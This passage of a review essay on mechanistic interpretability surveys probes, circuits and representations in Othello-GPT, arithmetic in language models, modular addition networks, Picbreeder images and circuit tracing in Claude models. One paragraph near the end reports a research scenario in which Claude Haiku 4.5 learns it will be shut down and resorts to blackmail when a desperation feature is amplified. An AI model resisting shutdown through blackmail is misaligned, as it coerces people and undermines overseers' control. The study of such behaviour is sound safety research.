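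A different intervention shows that both units matter. If the researcher sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the output becomes 1, but it would stay 0 if only B mattered. Setting B to 1 rules out the explanation that only A matters in the same way. In a large network, though, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish between the possible explanations, especially if backup paths operate only in some contexts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers who can't decide between explanations report all of them.

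Some researchers believe that a network implements one particular algorithm and that better methods will find it. According to the paper, this may be true, but they still need evidence that rules out other algorithms. This matters for tasks with known structure because researchers start with a tidy explanation and, if it fits, have little reason to look for an untidy one that fits equally well.

### Order that simple methods miss

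Simple methods can also make a network look less orderly than it is, as happened when researchers used linear probes to look for black and white discs in Othello-GPT. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) found more structure even after the labels were corrected to "mine", "yours" and "empty". Linear probes for the whole board use 192 directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three labels, but this list doesn't show that "C3 is mine" and "C3 is yours" concern the same square.

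Lee and colleagues built a probe that learns one vector r for each square and one vector f for each label. It treats the board as a table B, the sum over all squares of each square's vector multiplied by the vector of its label:

B = Σ r(s) f(label of s)ᵀ

To check whether square s has label c, the probe computes

score = r(s)ᵀ B f(c)

If the square vectors have length 1 and are all at right angles, the other squares contribute nothing to this calculation. The result is then the similarity between the square's actual label and c, which is highest when c is the right label, provided the label vectors are equally long. The probe's square vectors had only 52 dimensions, so the 64 vectors had to overlap a little, as in superposition. The probe still read the board with 99% accuracy, and it used 56,582 learned numbers, compared with 98,304 for the linear probes. When the researchers compressed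 the linear probes to the same size without assuming a structure of squares and labels, accuracy fell to 85%.

The square vectors also reflected the layout of the board, although the probe had no information about which squares are adjacent. About 60% of each vector's nearest neighbours belonged to neighbouring squares. The number of rows and columns between two squares explained 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors were. To see how much of this came from the probe itself, Lee and colleagues also trained it on the same boards in a random code and on boards with randomly coloured squares. Board distance then explained 24% and 3% of the variation, respectively. The probe and the statistics of the game therefore account for some of the pattern, but not all.

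Lee and colleagues mention a similar case in a small transformer that multiplies numbers. Linear directions are enough to read each digit, but together the ten digits form a pentagonal prism, arranged by parity and by remainder after division by 5.

The Othello result has two limits. A researcher has to know what structure to look for, just as Lampinen and colleagues had to know which four digits mattered. Interventions also don't show which description is right, since editing the board through the new probe and editing it through the separate linear directions both gave almost no errors. Lee and colleagues claim only that the network's 192 directions can be factored into separate codes for squares and labels, not that the network itself works with those codes.

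### How far controls and interventions help

Defenders of these methods can reply that random baselines and interventions exposed most of the problems above, and that good findings pass both tests. The Othello board finding passed both. Randomly disturbing the network's activity might have spoiled its predictions, but it would hardly have made the network predict the legal moves for the edited board.

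But interventions need controls too. Sparse autoencoders with random parts scored about 0.6 on Korznikov and colleagues' fact-editing test, which was an intervention. In *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), researchers took a direction that supposedly represented a cue in the language model Qwen3-1.7B and erased it from the model's activity. They then erased a direction fitted to shuffled labels, with edits of about the same size. Erasing this meaningless direction produced 61 to 76% of the original effect. Results from all three models they tested fell short of their standard for showing that an effect was specific to the cue.

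Known structure makes such controls more powerful. From the rules of Othello, researchers can predict which squares should become legal after an edit and which shouldn't, so a wrong account can fail in many ways. With a feature in a chatbot, they can often predict only that some kind of answer should become more likely, and many disturbances could have that effect. Even a detailed prediction can mislead if researchers have too much freedom in matching a proposed algorithm to the network's activity. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that a flexible enough match can give a high score to an algorithm the network doesn't implement.

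Controls are also better at catching false order than at finding what a method has missed. Lampinen and colleagues point out that researchers usually choose what to intervene on with the same tools that favour easy features. A strong intervention can also override other mechanisms that normally contribute, so the mechanism under study looks like the only one. Researchers can guard against this by checking what their explanation leaves out. In the modular addition network, deleting everything except the five known frequencies improved the predictions, which is good evidence that the explanation had left out nothing the task needed. Researchers could run this check because they had a complete list of the possible sums and the right answer to each.

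## Tasks with known structure that gave untidy or disputed mechanisms

A widely discussed study of arithmetic in language models did not find the few fixed steps that children learn for adding and subtracting, and researchers still disagree about how these models add. If researchers always found the structure they already knew, arithmetic should have given them one of their tidiest results, because the steps are known and the answers are easy to check. Board games, modular addition and a drawing of a skull have led to similar disputes.

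### Many narrow rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four language models with 6 to 70 billion parameters. They used only short arithmetic problems that the model answered correctly, such as "226 − 68 =". The numbers were small enough for the model to read each as a single token.

Nikankin and colleagues first looked for the circuit behind these answers by replacing the activity of one component at a time with its activity from a different sum and measuring how the probabilities of the two answers changed. In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copied the numbers and the operator to the last position, and the later feed-forward layers produced the answer there. When they replaced everything outside the circuit with its average activity, the circuit kept 96% of the model's performance, measured by how close the right answer's score came to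 the highest score. For each operator, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the 16 later layers were enough.

Nikankin and colleagues then plotted each neuron's activity against the two numbers in the arithmetic problem. Many neurons followed a simple rule. For example, one was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Other rules concerned the range of one input, a remainder, or whether the two inputs were equal. They matched a neuron to a rule if the overlap between the problems that most activated it and the problems the rule covers met a threshold of 0.6. By this standard, 91% of the important neurons followed at least one rule.

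Suppose three neurons are active for 226 − 68. One is the real neuron for results between 150 and 180. The other two are invented examples of types the study found, one for results between 140 and 160 and one for results that end in 8. If each neuron adds one point to every number that fits its rule, 158 gets three points and no other number gets more than two, so the three together identify the right answer although none does alone.

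Switching off the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the sums that rule covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and affected other sums less. This is good evidence that the rules matter. But the 96% figure measures the circuit rather than the rules, and only on sums the model got right. The rules explain the model's mistakes less well. Sums it got wrong had more matching neurons on average than sums it got right, although the combined support of those neurons for the correct answer was slightly lower.

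### Circles behind the rules

A rule such as "active when the result ends in 8" describes when a neuron is active, but not how the network works out that the result ends in 8. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) propose an explanation in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, based on how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add numbers from 0 to 99. Nikankin and colleagues had also used the first two models.

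They found that these models represent a number a as a "generalized helix", which combines a straight line with four circles:

helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Here T is the number of units in one full turn of a circle, and C is a matrix that maps these nine values into the model's activity. To add 36 and 59 on the circle with T = 10, where each unit covers 36 degrees, the model would add 216 and 324 degrees. The total is 540 degrees, a full turn plus 180, which is the position of numbers that end in 5. On the circle with T = 100, the angles are 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, and their sum of 342 degrees is the position of 95. The T = 100 circle gives the approximate size of the answer, and the T = 10 circle gives its last digit.

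To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a sum with the wrong first number and inserted the helix for the right one. This raised the correct answer's score by 7.21 points, compared with 8.34 for inserting the model's full activity and 6.13 for inserting the leading directions from principal component analysis. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect. GPT-J's attention heads bring the helices for the two numbers together at the last token, layers 14 to 18 build the helix for their sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

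This account still doesn't establish how the model combines the two helices, which is the central step. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model uses the same trigonometric formulas as the modular addition network, but they could not isolate that calculation. The helix also did worse than principal component analysis on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, so it doesn't capture everything the model represents about numbers.

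The two accounts overlap more than their titles suggest. A neuron that is active when the result ends in 8 follows a rule, but it may do so by responding to a wave that peaks every ten numbers. The accounts disagree mainly about how the neurons work together. Nikankin and colleagues see a loose collection of rules, with waves as one ingredient. Kantamneni and Tegmark think the important neurons create and use a single helix, though they accept that the model may also use other methods. When they replaced the activity of the most important neurons with fitted waves, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with those neurons' real activity, so part of the mechanism may be less regular.

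Training details may affect how much of each mechanism a network learns. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) describes networks trained from scratch on addition. When the answer took several tokens, the network had to compute sums modulo 1,000, and it learned circles. When the answer was a single token, several strategies worked, and the representation depended on the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights. Both studies of language models used single-token answers, so a mixture of mechanisms would not be surprising.

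*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B calculates with months and days in two steps. To find the month eight months after August, it would add 8 and 8 in the ordinary way to get 16, then convert 16 to 4, for April. This revises the tidier account that language models simply move around the circle in which they arrange the months. The circle exists, but the model doesn't do the sum on it in one step. The paper covers only hours, days and months in a single model, and it cautions that other models may work differently.

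### One rule for each line of discs

Othello-GPT has led to a similar argument. The 2024 post *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* describes neurons that follow very specific rules. One neuron is active if a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. It then marks B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to the player who moved. This rule is reasonable because a move to A4 often captures discs along that row, but it can be wrong if the move captured discs along another line.

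Singh and colleagues later found short rules for nearly half the neurons in one layer and tested whether those neurons affect the predictions. For each square, they chose one line of discs that makes a move there legal and switched off the neurons whose rules matched that line. Outside the middle of the board, the probability of the move fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of positions where the chosen line made the move legal, but in only 8% of positions where a different line did. The neurons are therefore fairly specific, but the network usually still gave the move a substantial probability, so other mechanisms must contribute. Singh and colleagues mention one candidate, circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next without following such rules.

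Whether this amounts to a "bag of heuristics" depends partly on what a tidy mechanism for Othello would look like. A person can write one rule for legal moves and apply it to every square in a loop, but Othello-GPT has to assess all the squares at once, in a fixed number of layers, so it may need a separate detector for each case. On an 8 by 8 board, 960 combinations of starting square, direction and length can make a move legal. Hundreds of narrow rules are about what one would expect from a network that checks all of these combinations with 2,048 neurons in a layer.

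Narrow rules can also produce consistent behaviour together, without a unified mechanism. For example, the Othello network trained on random games did almost perfectly on the compression test. The neuron for A4 is a better example of a heuristic than the detectors for legal moves, because its rule can be wrong about the board.

### Clocks and pizzas

The standard example of a fully understood mechanism comes from a network trained on modular addition, but other small networks do the task differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues named the original method "Clock" and described an alternative, "Pizza".

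Both methods place the numbers on circles. The Clock multiplies cosines and sines to add the two angles, while the Pizza starts by averaging the two points. For 9 + 5 on the clock face, the midpoint of the points at 270 and 150 degrees lies in the direction of 210 degrees. Doubling that angle gives 420 degrees, the same total the Clock gets, which is 2 o'clock. Other pairs with the same answer, such as 11 and 3, have midpoints on the same line through the centre. The lines for different answers cut the circle into slices, which is why the method is called the Pizza.

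The average of two points follows the formula

½ (cos a + cos b) = cos((a − b)/2) · cos((a + b)/2)

and the same holds for the sines. The second factor gives the direction, which the network needs, but the first makes the signal weaker as the numbers get further apart. For 9 and 5 it is 0.5. For 9 and 3, which are opposite each other, it is 0, so the midpoint is the centre of the circle and has no direction. A Pizza network needs other circles to solve such sums.

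This lets researchers tell the methods apart. A Clock network should be equally confident at every distance between the two numbers, while a Pizza network should be less confident at some. Zhong and colleagues found the Pizza pattern in a network whose attention simply averaged its inputs, and the Clock pattern in one with ordinary attention. The original account therefore held for the network it described, but not for every network that had learned the task.

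The Pizza account was also incomplete, because it didn't explain how the network doubles the angle. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that the neurons do this by approximating an integral. Each neuron responds most strongly to one direction and acts like one of the thin strips used to approximate the area under a curve. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* later argued that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one more abstract method.

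### Shuffling five cards

Modular addition is a group operation, in which any two elements combine to give a third and every step can be undone. Doing one shuffle after another is also a group operation. Five cards can be rearranged in 120 ways, and a network can learn to predict which single shuffle has the same effect as two in a row. The order of the two shuffles matters, unlike the order of the numbers in addition.

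Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks solve such tasks with matrices. A branch of mathematics called representation theory assigns each shuffle a a matrix ρ(a), so that multiplying two matrices has the same effect as combining two shuffles. The network would then score each candidate c by

score(c) = trace of ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c)⁻¹

where the trace is the sum of the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. If c is the right answer, the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and the formula reduces to the Clock. Chughtai and colleagues found the expected matrices in the networks' weights and outputs, and deleting them damaged the predictions.

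In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues described a different algorithm in networks trained on the same kind of task. A coset here is a set of shuffles that share some property, such as the 24 that move card 1 to position 3. If the first shuffle does this and the second moves whatever is in position 3 to position 5, together they move card 1 to position 5, which leaves 24 possible answers. Similar facts about cards 2, 3 and 4 narrow these to 6, then 2, then only the right answer. A network could combine many such facts without multiplying any matrices.

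The same evidence could support both accounts because any pattern that depends only on a shuffle's coset can also be written in terms of the entries of these matrices. Researchers who look for the matrices will therefore find them even in a network that only sorts shuffles into cosets.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, gave a more complete description that draws on both accounts. They also tested it in a harder way, by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for the network with less work than trying every input. For 45% of their networks trained on shuffles of five objects, they proved an accuracy of at least 95%. The earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee, which shows how much they left out, though not that they are false. Even with the new description, more than half of the networks had no guarantee that high, on a task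 with only 14,400 possible inputs.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

In these disputes, the rival mechanisms were mostly tidy. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that ordinary training often produces much less tidy ones. Their fractured entangled representation hypothesis is that networks tend to split a single concept into several disconnected mechanisms (fracture) and mix up things that should be independent (entanglement). The ideal would be a "unified factored representation", with one mechanism for each concept and no interference between them.

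Their main evidence is a picture of a skull from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. Each picture was the output of a small network that takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. Visitors saw 15 pictures at a time and picked the ones they liked, and an evolutionary algorithm altered the networks behind those pictures to produce the next set. Visitors had no fixed target. The skull emerged from a long line of pictures, in which symmetry appeared well before anything that looked like a face.

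Kumar and colleagues converted the skull network into a standard layered form. They then gave a second network the same layout and random starting weights, and trained it by gradient descent, the usual method, to reproduce the picture. The two skulls look identical. Since each network's only input is a position, the researchers could draw every neuron's activity as a picture and compare all of the networks' internal activity.

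In the evolved network, most of these inner pictures are simple, left-right symmetry appears early and persists, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and the mouth. The trained network's inner pictures are an irregular patchwork, with no symmetry until the output layer. When weights are changed one at a time, some changes to the evolved network open the mouth or make the skull wink, while every change to the trained network only distorts the picture.

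A representation can look messy because researchers describe it in the wrong terms, as happened with black and white discs in Othello-GPT. To address this possibility, Kumar and colleagues also changed many weights at once in random directions, which doesn't depend on how one describes the activity, and the contrast remained. It also appeared with two other Picbreeder images and with networks that used a more standard type of neuron.

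The choice of comparison is a bigger problem. Most networks of this kind produce shapeless blobs, and the skull is one of the most striking pictures Picbreeder's users found. In choosing which pictures to breed from, users may also have favoured networks whose output changed meaningfully when their weights changed, which is what the weight test measures. The skull is also the evolved network's own output, so a compact way to generate it was bound to exist, and the trained network had to copy the picture without seeing how it was generated. A fairer test would use pictures that neither network had produced.

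The networks are also tiny and unusual. Each produces a single picture, and the evolved ones combine sine waves, bell curves and other functions that make symmetry easy to express. A language model is trained on many examples of the same regularity, which may lead it to use one mechanism for all of them. Kumar and colleagues consider this possible and suggest training a network on pictures of many skulls to test it.

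Gradient descent may not be the cause. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the same evolutionary algorithm, when given a fixed target picture, produced networks with many more neurons and connections than the originals. This suggests that the fixed goal matters more than the training method. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, kept the evolved network's sparse wiring, retrained the rest with gradient descent and got partly symmetrical inner pictures. They got a similar result by repeatedly removing neurons that duplicated others, which reduced one network from 5,477 weights to 343. Three standard ways of removing the same number of weights didn't produce this result.

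The effect also depended on the number of layers, and the best depth differed between pictures. Do and colleagues saw signs of the same order in pictures from outside Picbreeder, which partly answers the objection about the choice of images. However, they scored networks by asking an AI model whether the picture was still recognisable after a small change to one weight. A robust network could score well on this measure without having one mechanism for each concept.

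*Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that directly rewards order. Two of the researchers had also worked on the original skull study. They trained a second network to compress the main network's activity, and penalised the main network for activity that the second couldn't reconstruct. A network trained this way to draw Picbreeder's butterfly had much more regular inner pictures. The penalty partly selects for that regularity, so they also tried the method on division modulo 97. The network reached 99% accuracy on new problems in about a twelfth of the training steps that a standard method needed, which suggests that the regularity is useful, at least on a task that has a regular solution. They left large language models to future work.

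### Signs of fracture in language models

For language models, Kumar and colleagues rely mostly on behaviour and on other researchers' findings. GPT-3 could add up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers but got the total wrong for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. In 2025, GPT-4o could replace every second number in a list but failed when the list consisted of words. These tests were small, with three attempts at each prompt, and the models are now old. The failures also don't show that a model has two mechanisms for the same concept, because it could have one and fail to apply it. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake with animals. Kumar and colleagues say the fracture may have healed or training may only have covered it up, and behaviour alone can't show which.

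They also count the rules in Othello-GPT and the arithmetic heuristics as signs of fracture. The Othello rules are weak evidence of fracture if such a network needs a separate detector for each line of discs.

Two studies of arithmetic looked inside language models for something close to what the hypothesis predicts, though neither set out to test it. De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, gave 13 models the same sums in digits and in words. For each format, they took the 1% of units that most influenced the answer and measured their overlap with the units for digits. An overlap of 1 means the two sets are identical, and two random sets would overlap by about 0.005.

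| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with digits | Correlation between overlap and accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) |

An overlap of 0.145 means that the two sets share about a quarter of their units. The pattern within each model is evidence against fracture, even though the low overlap suggests it. Models were more likely to solve a sum in words when they used the units for digits, and they almost always failed when they hardly used those units. If they had a second working mechanism for sums in words, they should often have succeeded without the first. They seem to fail mainly because they don't always use the mechanism they have.

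Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, reached a similar conclusion from three Llama models. They compared plain sums, word problems and Python code, and found a compact set of neurons that the models used for all three formats. When a model solved a sum in one format but failed in another, they copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful attempt into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction.

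That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the neurons were in the later layers, where a linear probe can already read the answer, so copying their activity may have just copied the answer. The experiment shows that the formats share the last stage of the calculation, but they could still differ in earlier stages. Naganna and colleagues also identified the neurons from sums the model had solved, while de Varda and colleagues included the many it had not solved. Even with these limits, both studies found more sharing than the skull would suggest. The shared neurons still followed a collection of narrow rules, so a model can use the same mechanism in every format without that mechanism being a single algorithm.

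### How untidy findings reach print

Researchers do publish untidy findings, some in prominent papers, so a strong version of the critics' argument, in which only clean mechanisms get into print, is wrong. But the published untidy findings tend to have a clear story of their own. Nikankin and colleagues could name the types of rule and assign 91% of the important neurons to them, and Kumar and colleagues had a striking picture to set beside the patchwork. These cases are therefore little evidence about how many networks researchers failed to understand.

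The choice of examples can also favour disorder. Researchers who argue that networks are fractured have reason to choose examples where disorder is easy to see, just as those who hope for clean circuits have reason to choose modular addition. Neither the skull nor the Clock is a random sample of what networks learn.

Most of the revisions replaced one orderly account with another. The Pizza is about as tidy as the Clock, and cosets are no messier than matrices. Here, known structure mostly gave researchers several orderly explanations to choose from, rather than leading them to invent order, and they sometimes generalised from the first one that fitted. It also helped others correct them. Because they knew the right answer to every input, Zhong and colleagues could work out how confidence should vary with the distance between two numbers, and Wu and colleagues could test an explanation by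 trying to prove the network's accuracy.

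## Studying behaviour for which nobody can write down the answer

Researchers could revise each other's accounts of how models do modular addition because they knew the right answer to every sum. They have no answer key when a chatbot advises someone on whether to forgive a friend. The reply takes judgement, style and perhaps some persuasion. Many replies would be acceptable, and nobody can list the hidden variables in advance. People often use language models for work like this, so it matters whether findings from games and sums carry over.

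Without a known answer to check against, researchers can judge an explanation in three ways. They can use it to predict the effect of an intervention. For example, if a feature makes a model flatter its users, suppressing it should make the replies blunter without changing their facts. They can measure how much of the model's activity or output the explanation accounts for. Or they can use the explanation for a practical task, such as finding a hidden fault, and see whether it works better than methods that take less effort. An explanation can meet one of these standards and fail another. It may predict one intervention correctly but leave out most of the mechanism, and an intervention can be useful even if nobody knows why it works.

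### Tracing circuits in a production model

Two studies from Anthropic tried to explain individual answers from a commercial language model. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, apply it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was then the company's lightweight model. The method handles one prompt at a time:

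1. The researchers train a "cross-layer transcoder", a relative of the sparse autoencoder. From a small number of active features, it predicts what the model's feed-forward blocks will output. The version for Haiku had 30 million features.
2. They put the transcoder in place of those blocks and leave the attention heads as they are. "Error nodes" supply whatever the transcoder gets wrong on this prompt, so the output matches the original exactly.
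3. They draw a graph that shows how much each active feature contributes to other features and to the next token.
4. They prune the graph to about a tenth of its nodes, which loses about 20% of the behaviour it explained.
5. They label the remaining features by looking at texts that activate them, and group similar ones together.
6. They suppress or add features in the original model to see whether the graph predicted the effect.

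For example, Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph contains a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and a shortcut that skips Texas. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California features, the completion changed to "Sacramento".

The researchers knew the answer to that question and could easily guess the steps. They knew less about how Haiku would write a second line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". They expected the model to improvise and pick a rhyme when it reached the end of the line. Instead, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature made the model write a different line that ended in "habit". This is good evidence that the method can reveal a mechanism its users didn't expect, although Lindsey and colleagues found features for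 planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They also acknowledge that they didn't preregister their hypotheses or run a blinded comparison. The task also still had an easily checked property, since it is easy to tell whether a line rhymes but not whether a poem is moving.

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This doesn't mean they can explain a quarter of what Haiku does, because they judged for themselves what was satisfying and don't describe the prompts as a random sample. They chose the published cases from the successes, call them "undoubtedly a biased sample", and say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

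Ameisen and colleagues used random prompts for one test. After they removed the error nodes, the transcoder version of an 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. To exclude trivial prompts, they kept only those that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the figure for ordinary text could be different.

They also score how much of a graph consists of features rather than error nodes. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes the graph explains. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only influence that traces all the way back to the prompt. If features explain 80% of the input at each step, 64% of the influence is traceable through two steps, and only 41% through four. One of their example graphs scores 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement.

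The graph omits some of the most interesting steps because the method takes attention as given. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later says "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" caused this, but not how the model found the right word to copy. On a multiple-choice question, the graph also omits the step that picks out the correct option. Anthropic published a method for tracing attention in July 2025, according to RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, which relays the team's announcements.

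Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku used several routes to the answer on almost every prompt, and that these routes sometimes competed with each other. Asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model reached "basketball" partly through features for Jordan and partly through a general route triggered by the word "sport". The team describes massive complexity, even in simple contexts, as its most consistent finding. This supports the critics on one kind of tidiness, since the individual features were often readable but the mechanism as a whole was not simple.

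Later work from Anthropic showed that a readable label can reveal little about what a feature does. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe two features that are both active on "green" and look much alike. When a model was asked for the colour of grass, suppressing the first feature changed the answer to "red", but suppressing the second had no effect. The second feeds into features for the numerical colour codes that programmers use. When the model was asked for green's code, suppressing the second feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

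Goel and colleagues then gave the language model Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of similar-looking features. Only one feature in each group changed the answer to a given prompt, and the model had to rank the features by how likely they were to do so. In a group of five, guessing would put the right feature third on average. The equivalent rank was 2.8 when the model was given the texts that activate each feature, and 2.5 when it was also given information about what each feature feeds into. The test was small, and the researchers present it as preliminary.

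Most of these questions have a short correct answer, such as a colour or a capital. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* also checked the method on something researchers already understood. But Goel and colleagues also tried a more open-ended case, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 learns that it will be shut down and has the means to blackmail the person responsible. They strengthened several features related to desperation, and only one made the model resort to blackmail. That feature's connections had suggested that it was involved in acting on desperation, while the others seemed to concern talking about it. Interventions can therefore support a claim about behaviour that has no known correct answer, although a single scenario is little evidence of how the feature works elsewhere.

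### Counting characters before a line break

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* studied one behaviour in Claude 3.5 Haiku much more closely. The model can tell where to break lines in text of a fixed width, even though it receives tokens rather than characters. Suppose the limit is 50 characters and the current line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters long. Adding a space and the next word, "aluminum", would bring the line to 51, so the model should start a new one.

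Attention heads in the first two layers estimate the number of characters so far, and their outputs add up to a position on a curve. The average activity for counts from 1 to 150 follows a winding curve, and six dimensions are needed to capture 95% of the variation. A linear probe still recovers the count with an R² of 0.985, so the probe's accuracy doesn't show that the model stores the count along a straight line.

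Other heads rotate this curve to line it up with a similar curve for the line width. Each head responds most strongly to a particular range of remaining characters, and several heads together estimate the number precisely. The model represents the remaining space and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary ranks a place that needs a line break above one that doesn't about 91% of the time.

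The researchers tested the account by inserting the activity for a different count, which changed where the model broke the line. They also noticed that some counting heads attend to the symbols "@@", which appear in records of code changes. They predicted that "@@" would disrupt the count in ordinary prose, and it did, even when the line stayed the same length. Most of the 180 other character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect. The effect of "@@" would have been hard to predict without knowing something about the mechanism.

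*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* recommends studying tasks that are common in training text, that the model does well, and that researchers can easily check. Line breaking still has a known answer, because a program can count the characters at every token. The researchers suspect that the mechanism is so crisp because the model does the task so well. They used curves only for the character counts. To explain how the model chooses a word like "aluminum", they used features alone, and they warn that the geometric approach becomes difficult for concepts that are hard to express as a number.

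Known structure also helped the researchers make the discovery. They first tried probes and interventions without a feature dictionary and made little progress, partly because they hadn't thought to separate the current count from the line width. Features learned without labels helped them identify the right quantities. But dozens of features seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and their roles became clear only when the researchers tested them on text they had wrapped to known widths.

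T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same mechanism in models that anyone can download. For some of these models, the table shows how often they predicted a needed line break, how well a linear probe could read the character count, and how consistently the curve turned in one direction as the count rose.

| Model | Line breaks predicted | Probe R² | Steps in the same direction |
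|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.9% | 0.87 | 80% |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | 0.85 | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | – | 0.79 | 99% |
| Pythia 410M | 63.8% | 0.72 | – |
| GPT-2 | 12–20%, depending on size | 0.36 | 58% |

Better performance doesn't always come with a crisper mechanism. GPT-2 is bad at the task and has the least orderly curve, but Gemma 2 predicts line breaks better than Qwen3 and has a less regular curve. Size doesn't explain the differences either, because the largest GPT-2 did far worse than the smaller Pythia 410M. T-Tech suspects that the training data explains them. T-Tech also found that automatic descriptions of features often left out the features' role in counting.

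*The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* followed the curve's development in a small network trained on synthetic text. Early in training, deleting the dimensions that would later hold the count had no effect. As the curve took shape, the same deletion damaged the predictions more and more. This ties the curve to the ability more closely than studying only the finished model can, but the task again had a known answer.

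### What sparse autoencoders leave unexplained

Researchers often score a sparse autoencoder by the share of the variation in a model's activity that it reproduces. This score can mislead when one direction accounts for nearly all the variation. If one direction accounts for 99% of the variation, an autoencoder that reproduces it perfectly but misses 30% of everything else still scores 99.7%.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found an extreme case of this in the language model Qwen 2.5 7B. The autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variation but missed 33% of the variation outside the dominant direction, which the paper calls content. If w₁ is the dominant direction's share of the variation, then

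content error / total error ≈ 1 / (1 − w₁)

In the invented example this ratio is 100, and in Qwen 2.5 7B it is about 890. Across the models tested, standard autoencoders with 64 active features left 12 to 33% of the content unexplained. This was still better than principal component analysis with 64 components.

Some of the missing content may be noise, but nobody knows how much of it matters. In Lampinen and colleagues' networks, a feature that accounted for only 5% of the variation determined one of the two outputs, so a missing third could matter a great deal.

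Researchers can measure such gaps directly when they know the answer. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes a study by Karvonen and colleagues of a network trained on chess games. Their best sparse autoencoders scored 0.85 at reconstructing the board, compared with 0.98 for linear probes. An early layer scored 0.52 even though probes found little information about the board there. Many pieces were still on their starting squares, where they are easy to guess, and the score fell to 0.01 when the researchers excluded those pieces. The survey found no equivalent control in the standard tests for language models, where nobody has a complete list of what the model should represent.

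A model's behaviour can also depend on what the features leave out, even on a simple grammatical task. The survey describes work by Marks and colleagues on how the small language model Pythia-70M makes verbs agree with their subjects. About 100 features and other components explained most of the behaviour. But the smaller circuits that the researchers interpreted scored only 0.21 for how well they reproduced it, where 1 would be a full match. Removing the autoencoder's errors from the model's main stream of activity also severely disrupted the model.

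Another approach is to estimate how much of a model is needed to approximate its output. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) developed a way to estimate how closely a subgraph of any chosen size approximates the full model's output. They describe two phases of computation, one of which needs only a small subgraph, mostly from early layers. A small subgraph gives researchers less to interpret, but they still have to work out what it does.

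### Which findings carry over to other models

A complete account of a mechanism in Haiku would still leave open whether other models have it. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five ways in which mechanisms in two models can correspond:

- Functional: components in both models do the same job.
- Developmental: they emerge at similar points in training.
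- Positional: they occupy similar places, such as the middle layers.
- Relational: they interact with other components in similar ways.
- Configurational: they correspond to similar regions or shapes in the models' weights or activity.

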